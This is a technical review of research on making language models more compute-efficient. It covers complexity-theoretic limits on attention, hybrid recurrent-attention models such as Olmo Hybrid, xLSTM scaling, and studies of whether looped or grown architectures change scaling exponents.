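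SETH implies the orthogonal vectors conjecture. The v variables of a formula can be split into two halves, each with n = 2^(v/2) possible settings. Each setting becomes a vector with a 1 for every clause it fails to satisfy and a 0 for every other clause. If a vector from one half is orthogonal to a vector from the other, at least one of the two settings satisfies each clause, so together they satisfy the formula. An algorithm that found such pairs in n^1.99 steps would solve satisfiability in about 2^(0.995v) steps, and SETH would be false. In *The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture and Non-Uniform Circuit Lower Bounds*, Williams therefore presents an attack on the conjecture as a possible way to refute SETH.

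The refutation came by another route. In the last week of October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a weaker relative of SETH, is false, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Computational Complexity*, reported on their blog. Anthropic's paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reached the same result independently. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both algorithms as

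2^(O(v log log v / √(log v)))

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than v, which is enough to refute both hypotheses.

The lower bounds on attention survive the failure of SETH. Huang and Chen point out that the proof by Alman and Song, like a later one, uses the orthogonal vectors problem and so holds directly under the orthogonal vectors conjecture. They list the result of Duman Keles and colleagues under the same conjecture. Although SETH implies this conjecture, the failure of SETH doesn't refute it. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, writes that the conjecture remains open and that the new satisfiability algorithms are not known to speed up the search for orthogonal vectors.

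The conjecture has less support than before. It has lost the support of SETH, which was one of the main reasons to believe it. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) then refuted an assumption behind lower bounds for orthogonal vectors of moderate length. Within the same few weeks, algebraic algorithms refuted several other long-standing conjectures about running times. Chukhin provides some new evidence for the conjecture by proving, without any unproved assumption, that circuits of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of layers can do hardly better than checking every pair. But such circuits need exponentially many gates just to tell whether a count is odd or even, so the proof does little to rule out an algebraic algorithm like those that refuted the other conjectures.

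Even if the conjecture were proved false, a practical method might not follow, as the new satisfiability algorithms suggest. If the constant hidden in their running time were 1 and logarithms were to base 2, the exponent for a formula with v variables would be about 1.05v at 1,000 variables, no better than trying every setting. It would fall only to 0.75v at 2⁶⁴ variables. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) cites a note on OpenAI's version subtitled "exhaustive search below 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹". OpenAI said that practical improvements would need "significant further research", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results*.

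The fastest proven methods for attention have a similar problem. Huang and Chen's algorithm takes about n^(4/3) steps when queries and keys have four entries, a large saving on a long text. With 128 entries per head, as in Olmo 3, the exponent rises to 1.97. At a million tokens that is only 1.5 times better than n², before counting hidden factors that grow with the number of entries and would probably cancel the gain. DeepSeek's method can save more because the model only has to predict text well with the tokens that the indexer selects, not reproduce full attention for every possible input.

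## Do models that mix attention with recurrence learn more from the same compute?

Sparse attention keeps a record of every token but reads only part of it. Hybrid models replace most attention layers with recurrent layers, which compress the text into a memory of fixed size, as an LSTM does. Hybrids use much less memory on long texts, but it is less clear whether they train more efficiently. In the main large-scale comparison, a hybrid reached the same loss as a similar transformer with 35% fewer training tokens. A study of much smaller models found almost no difference in loss.

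### How recurrent layers became parallel

An LSTM has to read one token at a time because its gates depend on its output for the previous token. In modern recurrent layers, the numbers that control each update come from the layer's input at the current token, and the update only multiplies the old memory and adds to it. Researchers call this a linear update.

A program can merge linear updates before computing what the memory contains. Suppose the memory is a single number s. The first token replaces s with 0.9s + 1, and the second replaces the new s with 0.5s + 2. Together they replace the original s with 0.5(0.9s + 1) + 2 = 0.45s + 2.5, which is an update of the same form. The program can therefore merge neighbouring pairs of updates in parallel, then merge the results, and so on. For 1,000 tokens, this takes about 10 rounds instead of 1,000 steps.

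The memory in these layers is a table of numbers. Dborin (2026), in *You Could Have Come Up With Kimi Delta Attention*, derives it from ordinary attention by removing the softmax. The output for a query q is then the sum of all earlier values vᵢ, each multiplied by the match between its key kᵢ and the query:

o = Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q) = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

Here vᵢkᵢᵀ is a table that contains every entry of the value multiplied by every entry of the key. The layer adds each new table to a running total, S, and can then discard the key and value. S stays the same size however long the text is.

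Simple addition never removes anything. If a text assigns the value 10 to a key and later assigns 4 to the same key, the layer reads back 14. Mamba, a design that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, made the memory fade at a rate that depends on the current token. In its second version, though, one rate applies to the whole table. Gated DeltaNet, which several current hybrids use, can also erase a single item:

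Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜkₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜkₜᵀ

I is the identity table, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The decay α, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the whole memory. The bracket erases a fraction β of the value stored under the current key, and the last term adds the new value there, multiplied by β. If the old value is 10, the new one is 4, α is 0.9 and β is 0.5, the layer reads back 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.5. Values stored under unrelated keys only shrink by 10%.

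### What each kind of layer does badly

A recurrent layer has a fixed-size memory, which makes it bad at exact recall. Suppose a computer program lists m zeros and ones and then reads the digit at position 36. Because the position comes after the list, a recurrent layer has to store all m digits, and a long enough list will exceed any fixed memory. An attention layer can look up the digit directly.

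Attention is bad at tracking something that keeps changing. Suppose a program gives five variables different values, repeatedly swaps two of them, and then prints the value of one. A recurrent layer can update its memory after each swap. An attention layer processes all the swaps at once, but the effect of each depends on those before it, and a transformer has only a fixed number of layers to combine them. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can correctly predict the printed value for every number of swaps.

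Merrill and colleagues trained small models on both tasks. With 128 digits to remember, a purely recurrent model gave the right one 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, while the transformer was nearly perfect. On the swaps, the recurrent model was nearly perfect and the transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of swaps grew. A hybrid did well on both and also solved a combined task, in which the program swaps five positions and the model must then give the digit at one of them. Merrill and colleagues prove that some hybrids can solve this task at any length, while pure transformers (under the same conjecture) and recurrent networks can't.

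These results used a modified Gated DeltaNet, with 2β instead of β in the erasing term. The original multiplies the value stored under the current key by a number between 0 and 1, while the modified version allows any number between −1 and 1. A negative multiplier reverses the value's sign, which with the right key swaps two entries in the memory. Without the change, the hybrid's accuracy after 128 swaps was 36%, compared with 20% for guessing.

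### Olmo Hybrid compared with Olmo 3

Olmo Hybrid, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), tests this design at 7 billion parameters. It replaces the sliding-window layers of the transformer Olmo 3 with Gated DeltaNet, giving it three recurrent layers for each layer of full attention, and is otherwise nearly the same. The two models are almost the same size and were trained at about the same speed on about 6 trillion tokens each.

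Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and its MMLU score with 49% fewer. Adjusted for the hybrid's slightly larger size, these savings equal compute multipliers of about 1.5 and 1.9. Some of the gain may come from better data, since Ai2 trained the hybrid on the improved mix of text it had prepared for the larger Olmo 3 32B. The multipliers also depend on the baseline, and most of Olmo 3's layers already used a form of attention that takes less compute than standard attention.

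The hybrid was worse on some tasks, and which ones depended on the stage of training.

| Stage | Test | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training | Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 |
| Main training | Code | 19.6 | 17.1 |
| Main training | General questions | 68.5 | 66.8 |
| After further training on selected data | Code | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| After further training on selected data | General questions | 71.3 | 73.6 |
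| After preference training | MMLU | 69.1 | 73.6 |
| After preference training | BBH (reasoning) | 69.3 | 57.3 |
| After preference training | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.5 | 10.1 |

The early deficits in code and general questions disappeared after further training. The later deficits are more worrying because long reasoning is an important use of current models. Merrill and colleagues reused training examples developed for Olmo 3, which may not suit the hybrid. The hybrid's scores also fell sharply when it ran with a common software optimisation, probably because small rounding differences accumulate as the recurrent memory passes from token to token. Turning the optimisation off, or storing the memory at higher precision, largely fixed this.

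On RULER, the test of retrieval from long inputs, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, 14.1 points more than Olmo 3. More than half of that lead came from removing the hybrid's position encodings late in training, which Merrill and colleagues did not try on Olmo 3. When they extended both models to long texts by the same method, the hybrid led by 6 points. At 4,000 tokens, the hybrid was about 3 points behind.

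### The controlled scaling study

Merrill and colleagues also trained transformers, hybrids and purely recurrent models at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. All used the same data and optimiser settings, with between 10 and 160 training tokens per parameter. They then fitted a formula of the same form as the Chinchilla one to each architecture:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

| | Transformer | Hybrid |
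|---|---|---|
| α, all values free | 0.252 | 0.226 |
| β, all values free | 0.213 | 0.219 |
| A, with both exponents fixed at 0.22 | 71.8 | 70.1 |
| B, with both exponents fixed at 0.22 | 94.9 | 83.7 |

The differences between the exponents are within the margin of error, so the hybrid's curve is lower but not measurably steeper. The only clear difference is in B, which sets how much loss comes from limited data. To match the hybrid on that part of the loss, the transformer needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8 times as many tokens.

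Merrill and colleagues project that the hybrid's saving in tokens grows from 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion. This projection is much less certain than the difference in B, because it uses the fit with all values free. At 10²² FLOP, that fit predicts a loss 0.042 lower for the hybrid, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. The formula predicted the losses of both 7-billion-parameter models to within 0.3%, but for Olmo 3 32B it was off by about 0.03, which is as large as the measured gap between the two smaller models.

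The choice of recurrent layer mattered more than the proportion of attention layers. At 1 billion parameters, the average error on mathematics, code and question-answering tests was 0.682 bits per byte for the transformer, 0.677 for Gated DeltaNet alone and 0.669 for the hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and attention. A hybrid with Mamba-2 layers scored 0.698, worse than the transformer. Hybrids with attention in one of every two layers, or one of every eight, were only slightly worse than those with one in four.

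### Why would a more expressive model need less data?

Merrill and colleagues try to connect tracking swapped variables with MMLU, though the two seem to have little to do with each other. In their simple model, predicting text requires many separate skills, some much more common than others. A network learns each skill once it has seen enough examples, starting with the most common. If the architecture can express a skill exactly, the network can learn it from a few examples and carry it out with few parameters. Otherwise the network has to approximate the skill with something like a large lookup table, which takes more of both. A more expressive architecture would therefore learn more skills from the same text. The scaling exponent depends only on how quickly skills become rare, so in this theory expressiveness lowers the curve without changing its slope.

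The theory can explain the whole difference between 94.9 and 83.7 only if such skills are fairly common. Suppose a skill the architecture can't express takes ten times as many examples to learn. By the theory's formula, B is then 1 + 0.66ε times as large as it would otherwise be, where ε is the share of all skills that are of this kind. About a fifth of the skills needed to predict text would have to be ones that the hybrid can express and the transformer can't. If those skills took a hundred times as many examples, the share would still have to be about 8%. Merrill and colleagues warn against taking the theory's numbers literally.

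Merrill and colleagues' own experiments also give the theory mixed support. Mamba is less expressive than the modified Gated DeltaNet, and hybrids that used it did worse, as the theory predicts. But hybrids with the original Gated DeltaNet, which is also thought to be less expressive than the modified version, did just as well, at 0.667 bits per byte against 0.669. Merrill and colleagues accept that something else, such as more stable training, may explain part of the gain.

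Another theoretical result is less favourable to hybrids. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) shows that adding even exponentially many recurrent layers of this linear kind to a few layers of full attention brings only a marginal gain. Hybrids can be provably better at one task and still gain little on others, so neither result settles how much recurrence helps with ordinary text.

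### A study that found no gain in loss

In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared a full-attention transformer with six hybrids, three with sliding windows and three with recurrent layers, including Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2. They fitted scaling laws to models of 15 to 65 million parameters, not counting the tables that convert tokens to numbers, and checked them at 104 million. When they extended the fits to 480 million parameters, the loss curves of all seven designs nearly coincided.

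The small size of these models doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Merrill and colleagues saw a clear advantage at 100 million parameters. One possible reason is that the two teams matched their models differently. Merrill and colleagues kept the number of layers and the width the same, which gave the hybrids more parameters, although their fitted formula accounts for this. Qiao and colleagues adjusted their models to similar sizes. They also trained on 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter, so less of the loss came from a shortage of data, and Merrill and colleagues had found the hybrid's advantage in that part of the loss. Qiao and colleagues' experiments are too small to refute the result at 7 billion parameters, but they make it less certain that recurrence caused it.

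The two teams also explain performance on long texts differently. Merrill and colleagues credit the recurrent layers. Qiao and colleagues tested this in already trained models by limiting one kind of layer at a time to roughly the last 2,048 tokens. Limiting full attention made long-range prediction much worse, while limiting the recurrent layers had little effect. The recurrent layers therefore held little information from far back in the text, at least in these small models.

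The layers that use less compute did affect how quickly the full-attention layers learned to retrieve distant information. Hybrids with a window of 2,048 tokens learned this more slowly than those with a window of 128, probably because the larger window already supplied most of what the model needed to predict the next token. All the designs reached similar levels after enough training. In a sliding-window hybrid with 0.66 billion parameters, removing position encodings from the full-attention layers raised the RULER score at 16,000 tokens from 46.1 to 52.9. A similar change gave Olmo Hybrid its largest gain on long texts, so part of that gain may not require recurrence.

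### xLSTM and the case for recurrence alone

If recurrent layers train more efficiently, a model might not need attention at all. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* tests this by comparing xLSTM, a recurrent model with a linear update and no attention, with transformers like Llama 2. Its 672 training runs covered models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, mostly trained on passages of 8,192 tokens. xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformers for the same compute across the whole range, from about 3 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP.

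According to the paper, xLSTM's advantage comes from model size rather than greater expressiveness. When each architecture used its best size for a given compute budget, models with equal parameter counts had about the same loss. But xLSTM's recurrent layers need less arithmetic than attention, so the same compute can train a larger model. The advantage should therefore depend on text length and model width. On passages of 8,192 tokens, comparing tokens takes about 40% of a standard transformer's arithmetic if the width is 1,024, but only about 14% if it is 4,096. If the reduced arithmetic is the whole explanation, the saving at this length should shrink in wider models.

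The transformers in this study used full attention in every layer, so the baseline needs more compute than Olmo 3. Several of the researchers work at NXAI, the company that maintains the xLSTM code. A larger concern is that the study measured loss but not performance on tasks. In tests by Merrill and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter xLSTM scored only 28.6 on RULER at 4,000 tokens, though it had trained on only a third as much text as Olmo Hybrid. Falcon Mamba, another purely recurrent model, had trained on about as much text as Olmo Hybrid. It scored 68.2 at 4,000 tokens but 4.7 at 32,000, where Olmo Hybrid scored 86.4. The training data differed, but these results fit the weakness in recall that the toy task exposed.

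### Which large models use hybrids?

Most developers who have adopted recurrence have kept some attention. Alibaba uses Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear uses a variant in which each entry of the key has its own decay rate, and Dborin reports that the latest Kimi models use it too. Nvidia's Nemotron and IBM's Granite models have Mamba layers, according to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*.

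| Model | Recurrent layer | Layers with attention |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear | Kimi Delta Attention | 25% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Mamba-2 | 15% |
| Nemotron-H | Mamba-2 | 8% |

Other developers have made attention more efficient without using recurrence. DeepSeek and Z.ai use sparse attention, while OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma 3 and StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash combine full attention with sliding windows. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the architectures of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell how many of them are hybrids.

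One reason to stay with attention is that the benefit of switching is uncertain and a failed training run is expensive. Merrill and colleagues say the field is still divided on whether hybrids are worth that risk. Software is another obstacle. Olmo Hybrid generated text faster than Olmo 3 at most lengths, but it was usually slower with a problematic optimisation turned off.

Developers can now put recurrent layers into a trained transformer, as they can with sparse attention. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, train recurrent layers to imitate the attention layers of an existing model. They then test different combinations to decide which attention layers to keep, and train the resulting hybrid to reproduce the original model's predictions. For models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, choosing the layers took less than four GPU-hours. Conversion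 makes it cheaper to get a hybrid's savings in memory and running costs, but it can't recover any compute a hybrid might have saved in the original training.

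## Can a new architecture change the slope of the scaling curve?

A design with a steeper scaling curve would save more compute the larger the training run. The transformer probably had this advantage over the LSTM, according to Gundlach and colleagues, but researchers disagree about whether another design could have it over the transformer. Two theories from 2026 suggest that current networks share the same scaling exponents and that most architectural changes do not affect them. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports an exponent about 5% larger than an ordinary transformer's after changing how the network uses its depth. If that result holds at larger scales, the compute saving will grow slowly, from 1.6-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP to 2.7-fold at 10²⁵.

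### How much a steeper slope is worth

Suppose two designs reach the same loss with compute C₀, but the old one has a scaling exponent of γ₁ and the new one a larger exponent, γ₂. If the old design's budget rises to C, the new design can match it with a smaller budget C′, where

(C′/C₀)^(−γ₂) = (C/C₀)^(−γ₁)

Solving for C′ gives the compute multiplier:

C/C′ = (C/C₀)^(1 − γ₁/γ₂)

If the old design's exponent is 0.10, the multiplier grows like this:

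| Exponent of the new design | After a 10,000-fold rise in compute | After a million-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.11 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 0.12 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 0.15 | 22 | 100 |

A small improvement in slope eventually beats a constant gain. A design that initially matches the old one but has an exponent of 0.11 would overtake the constant 1.67-fold gain from a 5% cut in reducible loss once compute had risen about 280-fold. But an improvement this small could not in practice reproduce the transformer's estimated 352-fold advantage over the LSTM, because that would take a 10²⁸-fold rise in compute. Another gain on that scale would need a much steeper slope or a large saving from the start.

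Exponents from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the loss floor each study assumes. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls as C^(−0.050) (recounted in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026), but they fitted the total loss without a floor. If a third of the loss is reducible, an exponent of 0.15 for the reducible part looks like 0.05 for the total. A fair comparison of two designs' slopes therefore also needs the same floor for both.

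### Why the exponents might be fixed

Most researchers have believed that a better architecture lowers the scaling curve without changing its slope. Chen and colleagues trace this view to work by Joel Hestness and colleagues in 2017 and Yamini Bansal and colleagues in 2022. Bansal's team found that the exponent for data in translation systems stayed about the same when they changed the architecture or the noise in the training text.

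Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, offer an explanation. They argue that three mechanisms fix the exponents of current language models, whose loss they write as

L = L₀ + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

Here L₀ is the floor, D the number of training tokens, m the model's width and ℓ its number of layers. The three coefficients c depend on the data and the architecture.

The data term comes from softmax, which transformers use for final predictions as well as in attention. The next token is often nearly certain, and as the model's probabilities approach certainty, each training step corrects them less. Liu and Gore calculate that this part of the loss is inversely proportional to the cube root of training time, regardless of the text. Training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens if the model sees each token once.

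The width term arises because a model represents far more concepts than it has entries in each token's list, so the representations overlap and cause an error proportional to 1/m. The depth term comes from averaging the errors of the layers, which in trained models seem to make similar small corrections instead of building on one another. This averaging leaves a loss proportional to 1/ℓ.

These terms determine how loss falls with compute. A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters, so if width and depth grow together, both are proportional to N^(1/3), and so the width and depth terms combine into one proportional to N^(−1/3). In general, if the two parts of the loss fall as N^(−α) and D^(−β), the best division of compute gives

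γ = αβ/(α + β)

With α and β both equal to 1/3, γ is 1/6. Halving the reducible loss would then take 2⁶, or 64, times the compute.

Large compute savings would still be possible with a fixed exponent. By Liu and Gore's formula, halving c_ℓ means half as many layers could do the same work, which halves the compute needed. Halving c_m cuts compute by a factor of 4, and halving c_D cuts it by a factor of 8. These factors would be the same at every scale. Liu and Gore therefore urge researchers to study the coefficients.

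They tested the formula on losses from three existing families of models: Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer. When they let the time exponent vary for four Pythia models, it was between 0.31 and 0.37, close to the predicted 1/3. The evidence for the width and depth terms is weaker. Pythia covers a limited range of sizes, and Farseer's models keep the same ratio of width to depth, so the two effects can't be separated in their losses. All three families are also fairly standard transformers, so good fits to them can't show that a different design would have the same exponents.

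Liu and Gore predict that mixtures of experts and looped transformers will change only the coefficients, provided the three mechanisms still operate. They also cite preliminary evidence that other classes of model have better exponents. A better exponent might come from changing how a model uses depth. In a simplified network they analysed, the depth term fell as 1/ℓ³ when the layers acted as successive steps of one smooth process. Putting that term into the same formulas gives α = 3/7 and a scaling exponent of 3/16, or 0.188 instead of 0.167. Such a design's multiplier would reach about 2.8 after a 10,000-fold rise in compute.

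### Exponents from the statistics of language

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) use the statistics of text to derive the exponent for data. Tokens far apart in a text are less strongly correlated than close ones. A model can use a correlation only if it has seen enough text to distinguish it from chance fluctuations, which shrink as D^(−1/2), where D is the amount of training text. If the correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−b), the longest distance over which the model can use earlier tokens therefore grows as D^(1/(2b)).

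Using more of the earlier text makes the next token less uncertain. If the uncertainty approaches its limit as n^(−g), the reducible loss falls as

D^(−g/(2b))

For TinyStories, a collection of short AI-written stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured b = 0.88 and g = 0.325, which gives an exponent of 0.185. With 100 times as much text, a model could use context about 14 times longer, and its reducible loss would fall by 57%. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141.

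Cagnetta and colleagues predicted the rates of improvement without fitting anything to the overall learning curves, and models in the styles of GPT-2 and Llama improved at about those rates. This is impressive evidence, but it covers a small range. These models could use earlier tokens only up to a few tens of tokens back, while current models read hundreds of thousands of tokens.

The theory also assumes that a network quickly learns to use all the context within its reach, and whether it does depends on its architecture. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks to have worse exponents. In earlier experiments on simple artificial languages, convolutional networks did better than the theory allows, so the team doesn't rule out an undiscovered class of architectures with larger exponents. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) cites another exception from physics, where networks that predict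 the forces between atoms had different scaling exponents when researchers built the symmetries of the problem into the architecture.

The two theories disagree about the data exponent, β. Liu and Gore put it at 1/3 for nearly any text, and suggest that exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 describe an earlier stage of training, before the model's predictions become confident. Even if Cagnetta and colleagues are right about data, their theory fixes only β, so a new architecture could still raise γ by raising α, although γ could never exceed β.

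### Growing a network during training

The main evidence that the slope can change comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained networks with three stacks of layers. The first stack turns each token into an early representation, e. The middle stack, or core, can run more than once. The last stack produces the prediction.

Chen and colleagues varied this design in three ways. The first, looping, runs the core again with the same parameters. The second gives each pass its own parameters, which amounts to building a deeper network. The third, growth, runs the core twice per token at first and four times later in training. Tokens early in training pass through fewer layers, so the same compute covers more text. A looped model grows by running the same core more often, while a model with separate parameters grows by copying the trained core and then training the copies independently. The largest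 model they grew began with 35 layers and ended with 53.

The remaining change was the boundary operator, which acts before each pass through the core and again before the closing stack:

BO(h, e) = Norm(h) + αe

Here h is a token's current list of numbers, Norm rescales it to a standard size, and α is a fixed weight. In a modern transformer, each layer adds its result to a running total, which tends to grow with depth. A layer that adds 1 to a total of size 10 changes it by about 10%. If the total is first rescaled to 1, the same addition is as large as the total. Rescaling therefore gives later layers more influence, and adding αe restores information from the start of the network.

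For each design, Chen and colleagues trained models of seven or eight sizes, using up to about 10²⁰ FLOP, and tuned the settings separately. The table gives compute multipliers relative to an ordinary transformer. Except for the 1.36, the figures for the looped designs are calculated from ratios in the paper.

| Design | At 10¹⁸ FLOP | At 10²⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper ordinary transformer | 1.08 | 1.08 |
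| Boundary operator alone | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Operator, core looped twice | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| Operator, two separate cores | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Operator, looped core that grows | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Operator, separate cores that grow | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Adding layers gave a constant gain, while the gains from the boundary operator and growth increased with compute. Looping the core twice did no better than the operator alone, so sharing parameters doesn't explain the steeper slope. Separate cores were 6–8% more efficient than a core looped twice, but used more memory.

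Growth is only partly an architectural change. The finished network is a deeper transformer with boundary operators, but part of its advantage comes from when the extra layers were added. The purely architectural changes reached multipliers of 1.25 and 1.34. These figures also cover only training, and the finished network runs all its layers for every token it generates.

### The comparison with GPT-3

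Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and found a similar difference in slope. They then used growth and separate cores to train a larger model, which finished with 7.4 billion parameters after 1.23 × 10²¹ FLOP. It scored 0.3865 on CORE, a set of 22 benchmarks. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 has an estimated score of 0.3852 and took 2.31 × 10²² FLOP, about 19 times as much compute, which the paper rounds to 20.

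Most of that difference does not come from growth or the boundary operator. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and was trained on different text, and its CORE score is an estimate from a separate evaluation. The saving is 1.8-fold for the same loss when the new model is compared with a modern transformer trained on the same text. The projected saving is 2.5- to 3.5-fold for the same benchmark scores as various sizes of GPT-3. Chen and colleagues call the 20-fold figure indicative.

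The 1.8-fold figure also depends on extrapolating the ordinary transformer's curve from smaller runs, because no ordinary transformer was trained at that budget. The 7.4-billion-parameter model's loss was 0.03 lower than its own curve had predicted, which is encouraging but also suggests how imprecise these curves are. A 1.8-fold multiplier corresponds to a gap of only about 6% in reducible loss, or 0.06 if the reducible loss is near 1.

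Further extrapolation gives the 2.7-fold saving at 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the budget of a large modern training run. At the fitted slopes, the saving wouldn't reach 10-fold until about 10³⁸ FLOP. This change is therefore far too small to match the gain from replacing LSTMs, even if the slope is real.

### Why depth might matter

Chen and colleagues suggest that ordinary transformers waste a growing share of their layers as they get deeper. Some layers hardly affect the prediction, and others may not be useful until late in training. If they are right, and larger budgets favour deeper models, reducing the waste would save more at larger scales.

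To test this, the researchers converted each layer's running total into a prediction and found the layer at which it came close to the model's final prediction. At 10²⁰ FLOP, this was layer 20 in the deeper ordinary transformer, layer 24 in a network of the same depth with the boundary operator, and layer 36 in the grown network. The grown network had more layers than the other two by the end of training, so some of its increase is to be expected. When the researchers made models wider but not deeper, the boundary operator gave only a constant gain, as the hypothesis predicts.

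Other evidence fits this explanation less well. In the basic comparison, the operator raised the multiplier from 1.12 to 1.25 but hardly changed the measured depth. The depth measure is crude because it can miss idle layers in the middle of a network, but the explanation is still a hypothesis.

### Looping when text is scarce

Looping was more useful when the models had to reuse text. Chen and colleagues trained models on the same 100 million tokens ten times. Larger models began to memorise the text, and their loss on new text rose. Developers usually counter this with weight decay, which keeps parameters small, but they have to retune it for each model size. Models that ran the core more times matched the best loss of the tuned ordinary design (with one pass and the boundary operator) using 2.2 times less compute.

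The best number of passes rose from about one at the smallest budget to about seven at the largest. Separate cores did not give the same benefit, probably because how much a model can memorise depends on the parameters it stores, not on how often it uses them. But with 250 million tokens repeated four times, the best number stayed between one and two, so looping may help mainly when developers have to repeat text many times. The experiment used very little text by current standards, so the 2.2-fold saving may not carry over to large models.

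### Other studies of looping

When text is plentiful, most evidence suggests that looping alone wastes compute. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* compared models that all passed each token through 20 layers but differed in how much they reused some of those layers. Running one block r times added only as much capacity as r^0.46 separate blocks. Four passes through a block therefore used as much compute as four separate blocks but added about as much capacity as 1.9 blocks.

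The looped models had a higher loss at every budget. In a larger comparison, with about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per model, the model with four passes still had a loss 0.061 higher, within the range of 0.05 to 0.08 seen in smaller runs. Since reducible loss shrinks as compute grows, a constant gap in loss means a growing disadvantage in compute.

Better connections between passes raised the looped models' exponent from 0.46 to 0.65. The researchers gave these models two parallel running totals and mixed them between passes. Models with two passes then matched or beat the ordinary ones at some budgets, although the ordinary models did not get the same modification. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that the boundary between passes matters more than sharing parameters.

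*Parcae* (Prairie, Novack et al., 2026) reports a clearer success for looping, but it uses a different comparison. At 1.3 billion parameters, the looped model scored about 3 points higher on CORE than an ordinary transformer with the same parameters and training data. The looped model also used more compute, so the result can't show whether using that compute for a larger ordinary model would have worked better. The paper also found that, for a model of fixed size, loops and training data should increase together as compute grows.

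Their work also suggests why earlier looped models may have underperformed. Some of these models multiply each token's list of numbers by a learned table between passes. If this step makes the numbers larger, they can grow out of control over repeated passes. Prairie and colleagues force the step to shrink them. Their model trained successfully at all five learning rates they tried, while the original design did so only at the lowest.

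*SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, reports a steeper slope for a looped mixture-of-experts model, which runs the middle half of its layers twice. To offset the extra arithmetic, the researchers made the model narrower, then added experts to restore the total number of parameters. They also adjusted attention to keep the KV cache about the same size. The looped model had a scaling exponent of 0.250, compared with 0.237 for the unlooped one. It saved 7–10% of compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and 15–18% at 10²¹.

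A saving of 18% is a multiplier of only 1.22, and how much it will grow is very uncertain. For the sparsest models, the estimated saving at 10²² FLOP is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 51%. The looped model's fitted curve also has a slightly higher floor, which makes the rest of the curve look steeper. Wang points out that the two models differed in width, number of experts and attention settings as well as looping. The result supports the combination of changes but doesn't show that looping caused the steeper slope.

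### Telling a steeper slope from better tuning

Tuning errors can easily create or hide differences this small. Between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP, the multiplier for growth with separate cores rose from 1.30 to 1.55. At an exponent of 0.11, that increase corresponds to 2% of the reducible loss. If the ordinary transformers were well tuned at small sizes, but poor tuning at large sizes raised their reducible loss by 2%, the multiplier would appear to rise by the same amount.

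Chen and colleagues found that the choice of training settings can understate or overstate a new design's advantage. When they trained models that had the boundary operator with the ordinary transformer's settings, the operator's advantage stayed constant instead of growing. When they kept each design's settings the same at every size, the looped and grown models looked better than they should have, because the ordinary transformer needed a lower learning rate at larger sizes more than the other designs did.

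Their precautions make poor tuning a less likely explanation. They tuned each design separately and fitted a rule for lowering its learning rate as model size increased. For the ordinary transformer, adjusting two more settings with size changed the compute multiplier by at most 3%, much less than the 19% rise from 1.30 to 1.55. The fitted exponents, 0.1113 for the ordinary transformer and 0.1168 for growth with separate cores, also differ by several times their standard errors. But those errors measure only the scatter around each fitted line, so they don't account for a consistent tuning mistake, which could tilt the whole line. The team fitted the learning-rate rules on small models and used the same batch size throughout, but larger models might work better with different settings.

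Liu and Gore could also reply that the models were too small. Their formula applies only to large, well-trained models, and they left out the two smallest Pythia models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, when they fitted the width and depth terms. Chen and colleagues' smallest ordinary transformer had 120 million parameters. The slopes of the two designs might differ at these sizes and converge at larger ones.

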